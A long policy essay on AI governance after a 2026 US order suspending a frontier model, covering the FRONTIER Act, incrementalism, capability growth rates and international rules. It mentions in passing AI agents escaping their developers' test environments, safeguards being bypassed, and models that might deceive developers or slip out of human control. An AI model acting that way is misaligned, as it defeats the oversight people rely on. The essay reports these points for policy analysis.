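
The Commerce Department had no suitable procedure to follow. The president had signed his executive order on AI security only ten days earlier, and the classified benchmarks it called for were not due until August. Officials had a report that someone had got past the safeguards of a very capable model, and they couldn't be sure how far the problem went. If it proved serious, waiting could let attackers do irreversible damage. If they switched the model off and the problem proved minor, they could switch it back on, which is what happened. By Collingridge's standard, it is reasonable to make a decision in ignorance if it is easy to reverse. Mayer Brown's lawyers similarly allow that the department used the tools it had, without ruling out more tailored controls later.

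The government may also have tried a voluntary approach first. Axios reported that the administration believed Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to the concerns. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. If so, officials had to choose between compelling the company and doing nothing.

This is a good defence of a quick pause, but a weaker defence of the one Commerce ordered. Written reasons and an expiry date would have added little delay. The order was aimed at foreigners, but it also took a defensive tool away from American security teams, because nobody had worked out how a company would check nationality in 90 minutes. Some of the harm will outlast the 18 days. European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own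 AI.

It is hard to tell how much security the government gained. Anthropic describes its commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and it had been cooperating with US agencies on testing for nearly two years. It regards the behaviour that the new filter blocks as routine defensive work. Government testers gained wider access, which covers the safeguards as well as the models. This looks like a real gain, though officials could perhaps have negotiated it without a shutdown. Anthropic says it supports a government power to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

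A published standard would also have protected the government from suspicion about its motives. In February the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Some observers therefore suspected that the June order was part of the same dispute. The evidence against this is that in late June OpenAI also limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request. But the government threatened Anthropic with prosecution, while it only made a request of OpenAI. Without stated criteria, outsiders can't tell whether that difference was justified.

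### Did rules follow?

Several of the main AI bills that advanced that summer were already under way before the June order.

| Measure | First public step | Position by late 2026 | Relation to the order of 12 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | State House vote, 27 May | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Earlier |
| Great American AI Act | Draft published 4 June | Its frontier-model part became the FRONTIER Act | Earlier |
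| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced 23 July | Not passed | Later, but based on the June draft |
| Senator Cantwell's framework | Published 7 October | No bill text at publication | Later, with a broader motive |

Illinois passed the only binding law on this list, which requires large AI developers to disclose their safety practices, report major incidents and hire an independent auditor every year. The bill passed the state House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk. In late May the governor was set to sign it (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*), and he did so in early July. California and New York already had similar laws, but neither requires the audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits do not start until 2028, and fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3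 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

Bailey cites Illinois as a state that acted because Washington hadn't. That is fair as a comment on years of federal inaction, but Illinois legislators voted two weeks before the federal order, so they can't have been reacting to it.

The first federal proposal also came before the order. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act eight days before Lutnick's letter. It would have required the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. It would also have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)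 reported that AI safety groups objected at once. One of their leaders, the former congressman Brad Carson, called blocking the states a "generational mistake". The draft would have moved some state laws to the federal level, including the one Illinois had just passed.

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part about frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, says seven weeks from draft to introduction is fast for Congress on any subject. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Large developers would need a published risk framework and a yearly audit. The largest would also have to hire a government-licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards are good enough, with a report at least every six months. Developers would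 have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would write the detailed rules within 180 days and review them every year.

One section of the FRONTIER Act bill covers the kind of action Commerce took in June. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could rest on a preliminary determination. The bill tracker PolicyRisk lists limits of about 45 days for a provisional order and generally up to 90 days for a final one, which the Secretary could renew. It adds that courts would have to handle cases quickly.

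Lutnick might have struggled to justify his June order under this bill. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Help with a cyber weapon counts only if that kind of help is not publicly available. If Anthropic was right that other public models could give the same help, Commerce would have had trouble justifying a finding of catastrophic risk. The bill would not necessarily make shutdowns shorter, since even a provisional order could last more than twice as long as the June controls did.

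The June order may have shaped the bill's emergency powers, but it was at most one of several reasons for introducing the bill. Obernolte and Scott Franklin, two of the bill's six sponsors, had signed the letter with the twelve questions five weeks earlier. But none of the sponsors mentioned the order in Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The only recent event any of them cited there was an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week.

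Earlier in the year, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had co-sponsored a bill on voluntary testing standards. Her October framework goes further. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would set safety standards, and the government and outside groups would continuously test models against them. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) links the change to a sharp rise in safety concerns over the preceding months. The framework specifically mentions AI agents escaping their test environments, which again suggests a response to the summer's incidents more than to the export order.

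None of this became federal law before the November elections. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill after it was referred to committee on the day it was introduced. In September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves, and President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Trump's remark amounts to an argument for ad hoc response. Republican leaders in the Senate were working on their own bill but did not expect a vote soon. By the end of September, the only AI measure Congress looked likely to pass before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026).

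The elections changed the outlook somewhat. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute in November, Londono (2026) notes that members of the new Congress have shown support for strict AI rules, but that any bill must survive a possible veto. He welcomes this as a chance for lighter regulation. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act could be less hopeful, since a president who can already shut down a model by letter has little reason to sign a law that requires him to explain his decision.

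The June order had a clearer effect on how companies and officials deal with each other. Trump's executive order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, so developers choose whether to submit their models for review before release. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't. Spencer Fane's lawyers conclude that the voluntary scheme has become coercive in practice. The scheme can probably deal with the next alarming model faster than any statute now before Congress, but developers still have no published standard for predicting when Commerce will step in.

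## Why might the least unsatisfactory transition be the realistic aim?

Long before anyone worried about AI, some political scientists and philosophers defended coping as the sensible way to govern. They thought a government that knows little, and whose citizens disagree, should take a small step from its present position, watch the results and correct any mistakes in the next step. This approach, called incrementalism, differs from waiting for an emergency and then stretching whatever law is available, as the Commerce Department did in June. For AI, it suggests aiming for the least unsatisfactory transition, which is the feasible path with the fewest serious objections.

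The argument rests on four premises:

1. Nobody can forecast the effects of AI well enough to design institutions for them.
2. People disagree about ultimate ends but can often agree on the next step.
3. Governments can correct small steps that go wrong.
4. Political opposition blocks comprehensive reform.

*The science of "muddling" through*, by the Yale political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959), is the classic statement of the case for small steps. The philosopher Karl Popper had made a similar case against utopian politics in the 1940s, and in 1988 the Berkeley political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied related ideas to dangerous technologies. Unlike the other claims, the one about political opposition, if true, means that governments can take only small steps, even where small steps are a bad idea.

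### Can anyone forecast well enough?

Lindblom imagines an administrator in charge of inflation policy. To do the job thoroughly, he would rank every relevant value, such as full employment, business profits and the protection of small savings. Then he would compare every possible policy, from abolishing markets to abolishing public controls, and pick the one that best served those values. Nobody can do all this, so a real administrator picks a simple goal, such as level prices, perhaps adds one or two others, and ignores the rest for the moment.

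The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes a more general argument. Popper reasoned that nobody can predict the course of history, because knowledge affects what societies do and nobody can know now what people will discover later. He also expected every large reform to have unintended consequences, partly because people never behave quite as an institution's designers suppose.

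The recent record of AI forecasting gives this some support. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra's median forecast was that, by the end of the year, the best AI would manage software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. Seven weeks later a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from about five, and Cotra called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Then in November the nonprofit evaluator METR, where she now works, put the best public models at up to 27 hours, close to her original median. METR had switched to new and harder tasks, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. It is still hard to say how well she did, even though she is a specialist and was predicting one well-defined quantity less than a year ahead. Predicting how the same progress will affect law firms or schools is much harder.

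The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related point about catastrophic risk in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Insurers can price car insurance using records of past accidents, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes or a precise model of how one would happen. Experts' estimates are therefore personal judgments and often differ by orders of magnitude.

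This is a good case against detailed blueprints, but many rules need much less foresight. A legislature can require someone to test new models for hacking ability without knowing which flaw the next model will find. A duty to report serious incidents needs hardly any foresight. A threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, needs more foresight, because it works only if computing power remains a good indicator of danger.

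Wildavsky distinguished two strategies for dealing with danger, and *Resilience vs. Anticipation* (2007) quotes his definitions. Anticipation is "a mode of control by a central mind", which tries to predict and prevent damage. Banning a medical drug is an example. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers once they have appeared. In *Searching for Safety*, he argued that resilience is usually better and that avoiding change carries high risks of its own.

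Wildavsky made an exception, though, for some large-scale harms. Ten years earlier, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that a society in a precarious position needs to anticipate the difficulties it could not recover from. People who fear an AI catastrophe think we may be in that position. They can accept nearly everything Wildavsky said about ordinary risks and still want some rules in place beforehand.

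### Do people agree on the next step?

Lindblom thought that people rarely settle their values before choosing a policy. The University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a set of teaching notes on his article, describes choosing goals and analysing the action needed as "closely intertwined" in his method. For example, people find out how much they care about privacy when they have to decide how much convenience to give up for it. The practical test of a good policy is then whether people can agree on it, whatever their reasons. In Lindblom's example, liberals in Congress wanted to extend old-age insurance to strengthen federal welfare, while conservatives wanted to extend it so that unions would demand less from private pension plans.

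Popper also thought people could agree more easily on reducing misery than on increasing happiness, because everyone knows misery from experience, while new forms of happiness are theoretical.

AI policy offers several examples of such agreement. Illinois legislators passed their safety law almost unanimously. Narayanan and Kapoor observe in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026) that people who expect AI to become superintelligent and people who think the idea is incoherent both support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. The first group may want audits to catch models that deceive their developers, while the second may want them to catch companies that mislead their customers.

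But people disagree about some next steps because they fear different things. Publishing a model's weights lets many more organisations build defences with it and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, but it also puts the model beyond anyone's control. Narayanan and Kapoor favour openness as a form of resilience, and admit that it could release an uncontrollable superintelligence if they are wrong about what AI can become. They conclude that compromise is unlikely to work on such questions. They instead prefer policies that people with very different values can accept, and that stay useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove false.

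That is a sensible filter, and fairly close to what Lindblom had in mind. But it doesn't determine what to do about open weights, and doing nothing also has consequences because companies keep publishing them. Small steps can also bring larger disputes, as the Great American AI Act did when its sponsors tied a disclosure duty to a block on state regulation.

### Can governments correct small steps in time?

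According to Lindblom, an official who has watched a series of small steps can make a reasonable guess about the next one. Travelwest's *No. 94 Incrementalism (or muddling through)*, a briefing for transport planners, gives the example of urban traffic, where officials who know which measures a city has already tried understand things outsiders don't. If a small step fails, little is lost, and officials can reverse it or try something else.

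Popper had a more demanding idea of a small step. His "piecemeal social engineer" creates or redesigns one institution at a time to deal with a concrete problem, tests it in use and keeps adjusting it. He wanted the steps small so that people could tell what caused what, which is nearly impossible when a government changes many institutions at once. He used "piecemeal improvisation" critically, to describe what grand planners resort to when their plans go wrong. His argument therefore supports changing institutions in small steps but gives little support to improvising. PHP's switch from consensus to majority decisions is a fair example of the kind of step he meant.

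Some steps are easy to reverse, like the June order and Anthropic's training delay, and others are not, like publishing a model's weights. Small steps can also add up to an outcome nobody chose. A firm that hands one task after another to AI may find after two years that none of its staff can still do the work, even though each step was easy to undo.

Correction also takes time. People have to notice the result of a step, work out its cause and agree on a change, and what they learn is useful only if the problem is still roughly the same by then.

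The political scientist Yehezkel Dror made this objection to Lindblom in 1964, in *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* He argued that small steps work only when the results of present policy are broadly satisfactory, so that marginal improvements are enough, and when the nature of the problem and the means available for dealing with it stay much the same. Where these conditions fail, experience with past steps is a poor guide. Dror also worried that Lindblom had given officials a respectable excuse for inertia. *Assessing incrementalism* places him with the sociologist Amitai Etzioni among the early critics who thought Lindblom was endorsing a conservative, piecemeal process.

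Before 2026 the security of widely used software arguably met Dror's conditions, because flaws appeared at a rate that maintainers could more or less handle and everyone knew from custom what to do. By the autumn AI had changed both the scale of the problem and the tools for dealing with it. Federal policy on frontier models fails his first condition in a different way, because Commerce had hardly any existing policy to improve on when it acted in June.

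### Five doublings in 18 months

METR's work gives a rough idea of how fast the problem changes. It measures an AI model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a skilled human if the model succeeds at it 50% of the time. In November 2026 METR estimated that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). At that rate, the horizon would double five times, growing 32-fold, during the 18 months that a law might take to pass and come into force. It would grow about tenfold between annual reviews of a rule. For comparison, the last column uses the seven-month doubling time that METR found in its original work.

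| Time between decisions | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth at 3.6 months | Growth at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 months | 5 | 32 times | 5.9 times |

In Illinois, for example, the governor signed the law in early July 2026, and its yearly audits start in 2028, at least 18 months later. If the trend continues, the first auditors will examine models with time horizons about 32 times as long as those of the models the legislators knew.

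That "if" matters because small changes in the doubling time compound. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's latest figure is about 110 days. The doubling time has been getting shorter, but it could also lengthen. Popper warned that a trend, unlike a law of nature, lasts only as long as the conditions behind it.

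The estimate of the doubling time looks fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's calculation, allowing for uncertainty in how long humans take to do the tasks. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If METR's 3.6 months were off by 10%, horizons would grow by a factor of between about 23 and 47 over 18 months. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, an untested source of bias that could change the doubling time.

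An incremental policy corrected once a year would lag behind a tenfold change, but a comprehensive law would lag further because it takes longer to pass and is harder to amend. Lindblom made a similar point in 1979 in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through*, a reply to his critics, where he argued that a quick series of small changes can transform the status quo sooner than an occasional large reform can. On METR's figures, an agency that revised its tests every three months would face less than a twofold change each time. Very few legislatures can work at that speed. A company, a standards body or a properly staffed regulator might, but the regulator would first need powers and money.

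### What the doubling time doesn't measure

This doesn't mean that AI will disrupt society 32 times as much in 18 months, because time horizons measure capability on a particular kind of task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and well specified, to be fair to both people and machines, while most real work isn't. METR (2026) adds that AI companies train their models heavily on automatically gradable tasks, so tests made of such tasks tend to overestimate real-world performance. A model that succeeds half the time may also be of little use to a hospital.

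The number is also easy to misread as a measure of capability. Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, equal multiples correspond to roughly equal steps in difficulty. So the factor of 32 is best understood as five doublings, each a similar step in difficulty, and it doesn't mean the later models are 32 times as capable.

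Progress on tasks that call for judgment is harder to assess. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a trial in which METR had models design new AI evaluations, none of which its researchers found useful. Some newer models have nevertheless gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task within a year.

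Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* asks why AI had automated so little work when it could already do many hour-long tasks. Most emails, for example, take less than an hour to write, but billions of people still spent part of their day writing them. This may be partly because people underuse the technology.

The opposite error is also possible, because a modest gain in capability can cause major disruption once it crosses a threshold. PHP's long-known weakness became an emergency only when an AI-assisted audit produced a working attack. No one could have used a chart of average capability to predict when that would happen.

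### Do organisations set the pace?

If society changes much more slowly than AI does, Dror's conditions may still hold. Narayanan and Kapoor gave the best-known version of this argument in 2025. They distinguish between developing AI methods, building products on them, and people changing how they work. Even a free product available to everyone on its first day takes time to change habits and workflows. Electric power had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. To benefit from it, factory owners had to rearrange their buildings around production lines and change how they hired, trained and supervised workers. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because companies could only safely expand testing a little at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected the economic effects of AI to unfold over decades.

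The labour market has mostly supported their view so far. Their 2026 essay cites the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts this part of their view, noting that US unemployment was below five percent, growth was average, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that looked vulnerable to automation. But those figures date from the spring, and employment statistics can hide trouble in a small profession.

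Mathematics changed much faster, since no university had to reorganise itself before authors could use AI or OpenAI could publish its results. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that a mathematician can try out AI easily and that mistakes in a draft hurt nobody, which isn't true of medicine. But they concede that an attacker doesn't need to go through the slow process of organisational adoption to cause harm.

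When a harm arises because employers, hospitals or courts change how they work, it develops only as fast as those organisations change, so small steps have a good chance of working. A single outsider who can act alone isn't held to that pace, so defenders need money, staff and procedures before the attack. Five months before its emergency, the PHP Foundation had acquired roughly these resources.

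Some critics doubt that AI is normal in this sense. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. It stresses that governance is urgent, as is work on alignment, the effort to make AI act as people intend. If AI became able to pursue its own ends against human resistance, slow adoption in professions such as accounting would not protect people. Narayanan and Kapoor regard that possibility as speculative and rely on the same defences against it as against human attackers.

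Their view also doesn't justify leaving institutions alone. In *The missing quadrant*, the essay from November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions by whether people take AI's transformative potential seriously and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow its effects. They criticise technological determinists, who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle. They are equally critical of people who treat existing organisations and professions as fixed and insist that technology fit around them. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Sceptics tend to stop at that observation, but Kapoor and colleagues want to know how to make the trials faster and more efficient.

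Resilience, as these writers use the word, also needs a lot of preparation. The 2025 essay expresses doubt that governments can identify AI's risks before people use it, and therefore caution about rules that depend on doing so. But the measures it lists as useful include early warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Most of these need legislation and funding before the shock arrives.

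### If politics blocks reform, does it allow small steps?

Lindblom observed in 1959 that democracies change their policies almost entirely through small adjustments. In *Incrementalism*, Bendor (2015) found that political conflict had become a stronger argument for this approach since then. He also found that hardly anyone now follows incrementalism as a complete strategy, but that its individual rules of thumb are widely used in many fields, often alongside the optimising methods Lindblom opposed.

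Congress passed no law on frontier models before the November 2026 elections, which fits the claim that politics blocks comprehensive reform. Narayanan and Kapoor blame multiplying procedures and decades of accumulating veto points, the stages at which somebody can stop a measure. But small, widely supported measures stalled too. In May 2026, they could find no concrete federal action even on transparency and audits.

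The executive then took a large step with its June order. A few weeks earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had described "extraordinary" interventions as those that restrict people because of harms that haven't yet happened, put the burden on companies that didn't commit the harm, and bypass normal procedures. They warned that a government that failed to invest in resilience might be "forced to take extraordinary actions". The order met all three criteria. Blocked legislation can therefore lead to abrupt unilateral action, which has none of the advantages Lindblom saw in small steps, because no one consults the affected parties and nobody has tried anything similar before.

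Anyone who gives up on institutional reform because of gridlock should expect it to hold back much of the preparation needed to cope well, too. Resilience requires money from the legislature, cooperation between agencies, and help for schools, hospitals and small councils. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this takes far more people than restricting a few AI companies does.

Reform is not blocked everywhere. Illinois passed a law requiring yearly audits while Congress was still circulating drafts. The claim that reform is blocked fairly describes Congress in one year, and politicians who use it to justify doing little are sometimes blocking reform themselves.

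### Least unsatisfactory for whom?

A society can find the path with the fewest serious objections only if somebody raises those objections. Lindblom thought most important interests had an organised "watchdog", such as a union, a trade association or a government agency, and that policy improved as these groups adjusted to one another. Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation* summarises his view that muddling through eventually responds to "a sufficiently broad set of constituents", and adds a doubtful "Maybe so." Lindblom never claimed that every interest had a strong enough watchdog.

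In June 2026 Anthropic could object effectively, with lawyers, access to officials and an open letter from security experts supporting it, while a student in Nairobi who lost the same model overnight had no comparable way to complain. In the PHP case the developers chose when to release the fix, and thousands of website operators who had never heard of the problem had to rearrange their day around the release.

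Popper held that relieving suffering comes before increasing happiness, and that one person's pleasure cannot outweigh another's pain. By that standard, a path that slightly annoys many people is better than one that ruins a few. Counting objections can easily favour the second. Suppose a mathematics department copes with AI by no longer hiring postdocs. The professors keep their jobs and the students keep their courses, so hardly anyone in the department objects. The harm falls on the applicants, whose objections aren't counted because they are outside the department.

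Popper's standard doesn't settle every case, since delay can also cause suffering. A patient with an untreatable disease has a strong claim against anyone who slows medical AI, and a worker about to lose a career has a claim against anyone who speeds it up. Popper did rule out resolving such conflicts by treating one generation's misery as a mere means to the lasting happiness of later ones. The word "transition" makes it easier to treat misery this way, because it suggests that the harm is temporary. It may be for society, but a mathematician who leaves the field at 30 because there are no posts is unlikely to get that career back when things settle down.

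## Why set norms and rules before the harm arrives, and do such rules last?

One reason to set rules before the harm arrives is that some losses are permanent. If a mathematician's career ends at 30, no later law can restore it. Another reason is lock-in, which makes a technology harder to correct the longer a society waits. Economists who study political power add that people who expect to gain power may promise to share the benefits later, but nobody can make them keep that promise once they have the power.

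### Lock-in

*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) defines a technology as infrastructure when people organise their work around it, need it to take part, and can't replace it without serious disruption. By that test, Fable 5 was nowhere near infrastructure when the Commerce Department shut it off in June. It had been public for three days, and Anthropic's older models still worked. If hospitals had used it to book appointments and plan shifts for five years, an official could hardly have shut it off so abruptly.

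Francisco Herrera, a computer scientist at the University of Granada, also describes how the dependence builds up. Investors pay for data centres, which make more capable AI possible. That AI may or may not make anyone more productive, but investors keep paying because they hope it will. Many people can therefore have a stake in AI's growth before anyone knows whether it pays off. Countries that are not at the frontier of AI, such as Spain and Chile, may come to depend on it without controlling the money, chips or models behind it. Herrera says this is a conceptual argument that he has not tested on data.

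Antoine Vergne, who works on public participation in government, wants societies to try out new forms of oversight before AI is built into their infrastructure. Adding democratic oversight afterwards becomes "exponentially harder", he writes in *Institutions Must Lead Now in Building Up Human Resilience*, a collection of expert essays from the Imagining the Digital Future Center. He is using "exponentially" figuratively, and societies can sometimes correct an entrenched technology, as the clean-up of polluting cars shows. Legislators who act early also still have to decide what to require, and if they guess badly, auditors and consultants will soon have an interest in keeping the rule.

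### Harm that nobody can undo

The most extreme irreversible harm would be losing control of AI. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned of a "tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

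If people lost control of such a system, they might never get the chance to pass a better law, whereas an unnecessary rule usually wastes time and money only until somebody repeals it. That difference is a good reason to act early for anyone who thinks the danger is more than negligible. It will not persuade people who, like Narayanan and Kapoor, think the danger is speculative, and it is weaker where the delay caused by a rule does permanent damage.

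AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to cause irreversible harm. In 2026 the EU banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, partly because of the lasting psychological harm to victims (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). A court can punish whoever made such an image, but it can't recall every copy. Lawmakers can ban this kind of harm in advance only if someone foresees it. The EU's original list of forbidden practices did not include these apps, so the ban came only after they were in wide use.

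### Promises made before power shifts

An AI company might promise to share its profits with displaced workers once it is rich. *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu, 2002), a paper about rulers and citizens, gives a reason to doubt such a promise.

According to the Coase theorem, when property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will agree on whatever arrangement produces the most, no matter who owns what. The political version extends this to governments. In Acemoglu's notation, a society's output is Y = F(X, P), where X is the conditions it can't choose, such as geography, and P is its policies and institutions. If the political version held, every society would end up close to the P that gives the highest Y for its X, because a powerful group that preferred a worse P would do better to accept the best one and take a larger share of the output.

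Acemoglu argues that societies often choose bad policies because nobody can enforce a deal in which citizens pay a ruling group to give up its power or not use it. Private parties can ask the state to enforce a contract, but no higher authority can enforce one against a group that controls the state. If the group keeps its power, it can't commit to not using it later, and if it gives up its power, the citizens can't commit to keep paying.

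AI companies are not in that position today. A state can tax them, sue them or order them to withdraw a model, so a company can still make a binding promise by contract. The argument applies fully only if a company becomes strong enough to dictate terms to governments, or if whoever controls the state no longer needs most citizens. Vergne calls the second possibility the "intelligence curse", a term he takes from Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. Elites now depend on other people's work, which gives those people bargaining power that they would lose if AI did the work.

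Reputation can partly replace enforcement, because a ruler who breaks a promise may be punished later. But in Acemoglu's model this works only while current output is not too large. Otherwise the ruler would rather take everything and accept the punishment. Much the same could happen with a company that has promised a fifth of its yearly profits to a public fund and would lose $5 billion in contracts and lawsuits if it broke the promise. With profits of $10 billion, it would save only $2 billion by defaulting, so it pays. With profits of $100 billion, it would save $20 billion, so the $5 billion loss would no longer deter it.

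*The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment, found that players reached better social outcomes when they had more ways to commit, even when using them meant redistributing power among themselves. This supports the mechanism, although laboratory players have far less at stake than governments or AI companies.

An ordinary law is also a promise that a later government can break, as Trump did when he scrapped the earlier AI safety review. In Acemoglu's historical examples, commitments succeeded by changing who decides. He cites work that interprets the seventeenth-century rise of the English Parliament as a commitment to low taxes, and the introduction of democracy as a commitment by rich elites to future redistribution. By that logic, a public fund that already owns shares in AI companies is safer than a pledge to create one.

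A more binding rule would also be harder to undo if it proved a mistake. The credibility argument conflicts with Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, so anyone who writes an early rule has to decide which matters more in that case. A claim on future profits probably shouldn't be easy to change, while a duty to report incidents can stay flexible.

Rodrik worries more about temptation than broken promises. AI's benefits are immediate, while letting it do our thinking erodes our understanding gradually, so he expects restraint to require deliberate limits. He thinks people should refuse to "accept" AI the way a patient accepts a terminal illness, because developers, employers, professions and governments all still make choices about it. His comparison with performance-enhancing drugs is apt, because an athlete who abstains alone may lose.

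But sports authorities can test for a listed substance, and Rodrik himself thinks students can't be stopped from using AI. A university that followed his advice would probably have to test what students can do without AI, rather than try to catch them using it.

### Two plans for international rules

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman and the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who both served on the UN's AI advisory body, call for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026). They published the article in July, as governments gathered in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Four days earlier, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had proposed a US-led forum without mentioning the UN.

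They give four reasons for going further than the current UN process. First, AI advances faster than governments can legislate or regulators can hire. Second, national rules diverge, although the companies and the harms cross borders. Most countries can't regulate frontier AI themselves, so many will import rules they had no part in designing. Third, many leading companies ask for trust while resisting outside scrutiny. Fourth, unless governments deliberately prevent it, AI will deepen existing divides in computing power, data, talent and bargaining power.

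The agency would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build expertise, and provide a trusted place to share information about risks. It would not license every model. A coalition of willing states could start it without waiting for the United States and China, though it would need both in the long run.

None of these tasks requires knowing which crisis will come first, and Chesterman and Hall accept that it may be one nobody has imagined. This makes their plan less vulnerable to the objection that AI's effects are unpredictable. But they also write that voluntary commitments can't replace public authority, and the agency they outline would have no clear authority over any company, so national governments would still have to provide that authority.

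They also argue that building guardrails before a disaster is "almost always cheaper" than repairing the damage afterwards. That is plausible for disasters that happen, but they don't attempt a full comparison, which would also count the cost of guardrails against disasters that never come.

Burnham's plan is to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would have four guardrails:

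- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

An inspector could check whether a company had reported an incident or let experts in. The promise that AI does what people want is different because, according to the AI Security Institute itself, nobody can yet guarantee it for more powerful systems. The institute is due to publish details of new standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. They may make the guardrails more precise.

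Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. That order makes some sense, because a British law would do little about a model that a foreign company trains and releases elsewhere. But although Burnham calls the danger urgent, he plans to wait for a group that includes the United States, whose president has dismissed the need for guardrails.

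At home he is also reacting to events. After a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he said AI tools had probably enabled, he ordered an investigation and a review of every department's defences. His government was already preparing a bill that would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, so ministers could use it to act on what they learned from the attack. They now plan an amendment committing the government to review whether the same rules should cover its own services.

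### What 386 experts thought

*Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports on an Elon University canvass of 386 experts. Of these, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years, and 56% thought it would come to influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions. Anderson and Rainie summarise the written answers as a call for an "institutions-first" agenda, because individuals coping on their own will not be enough.

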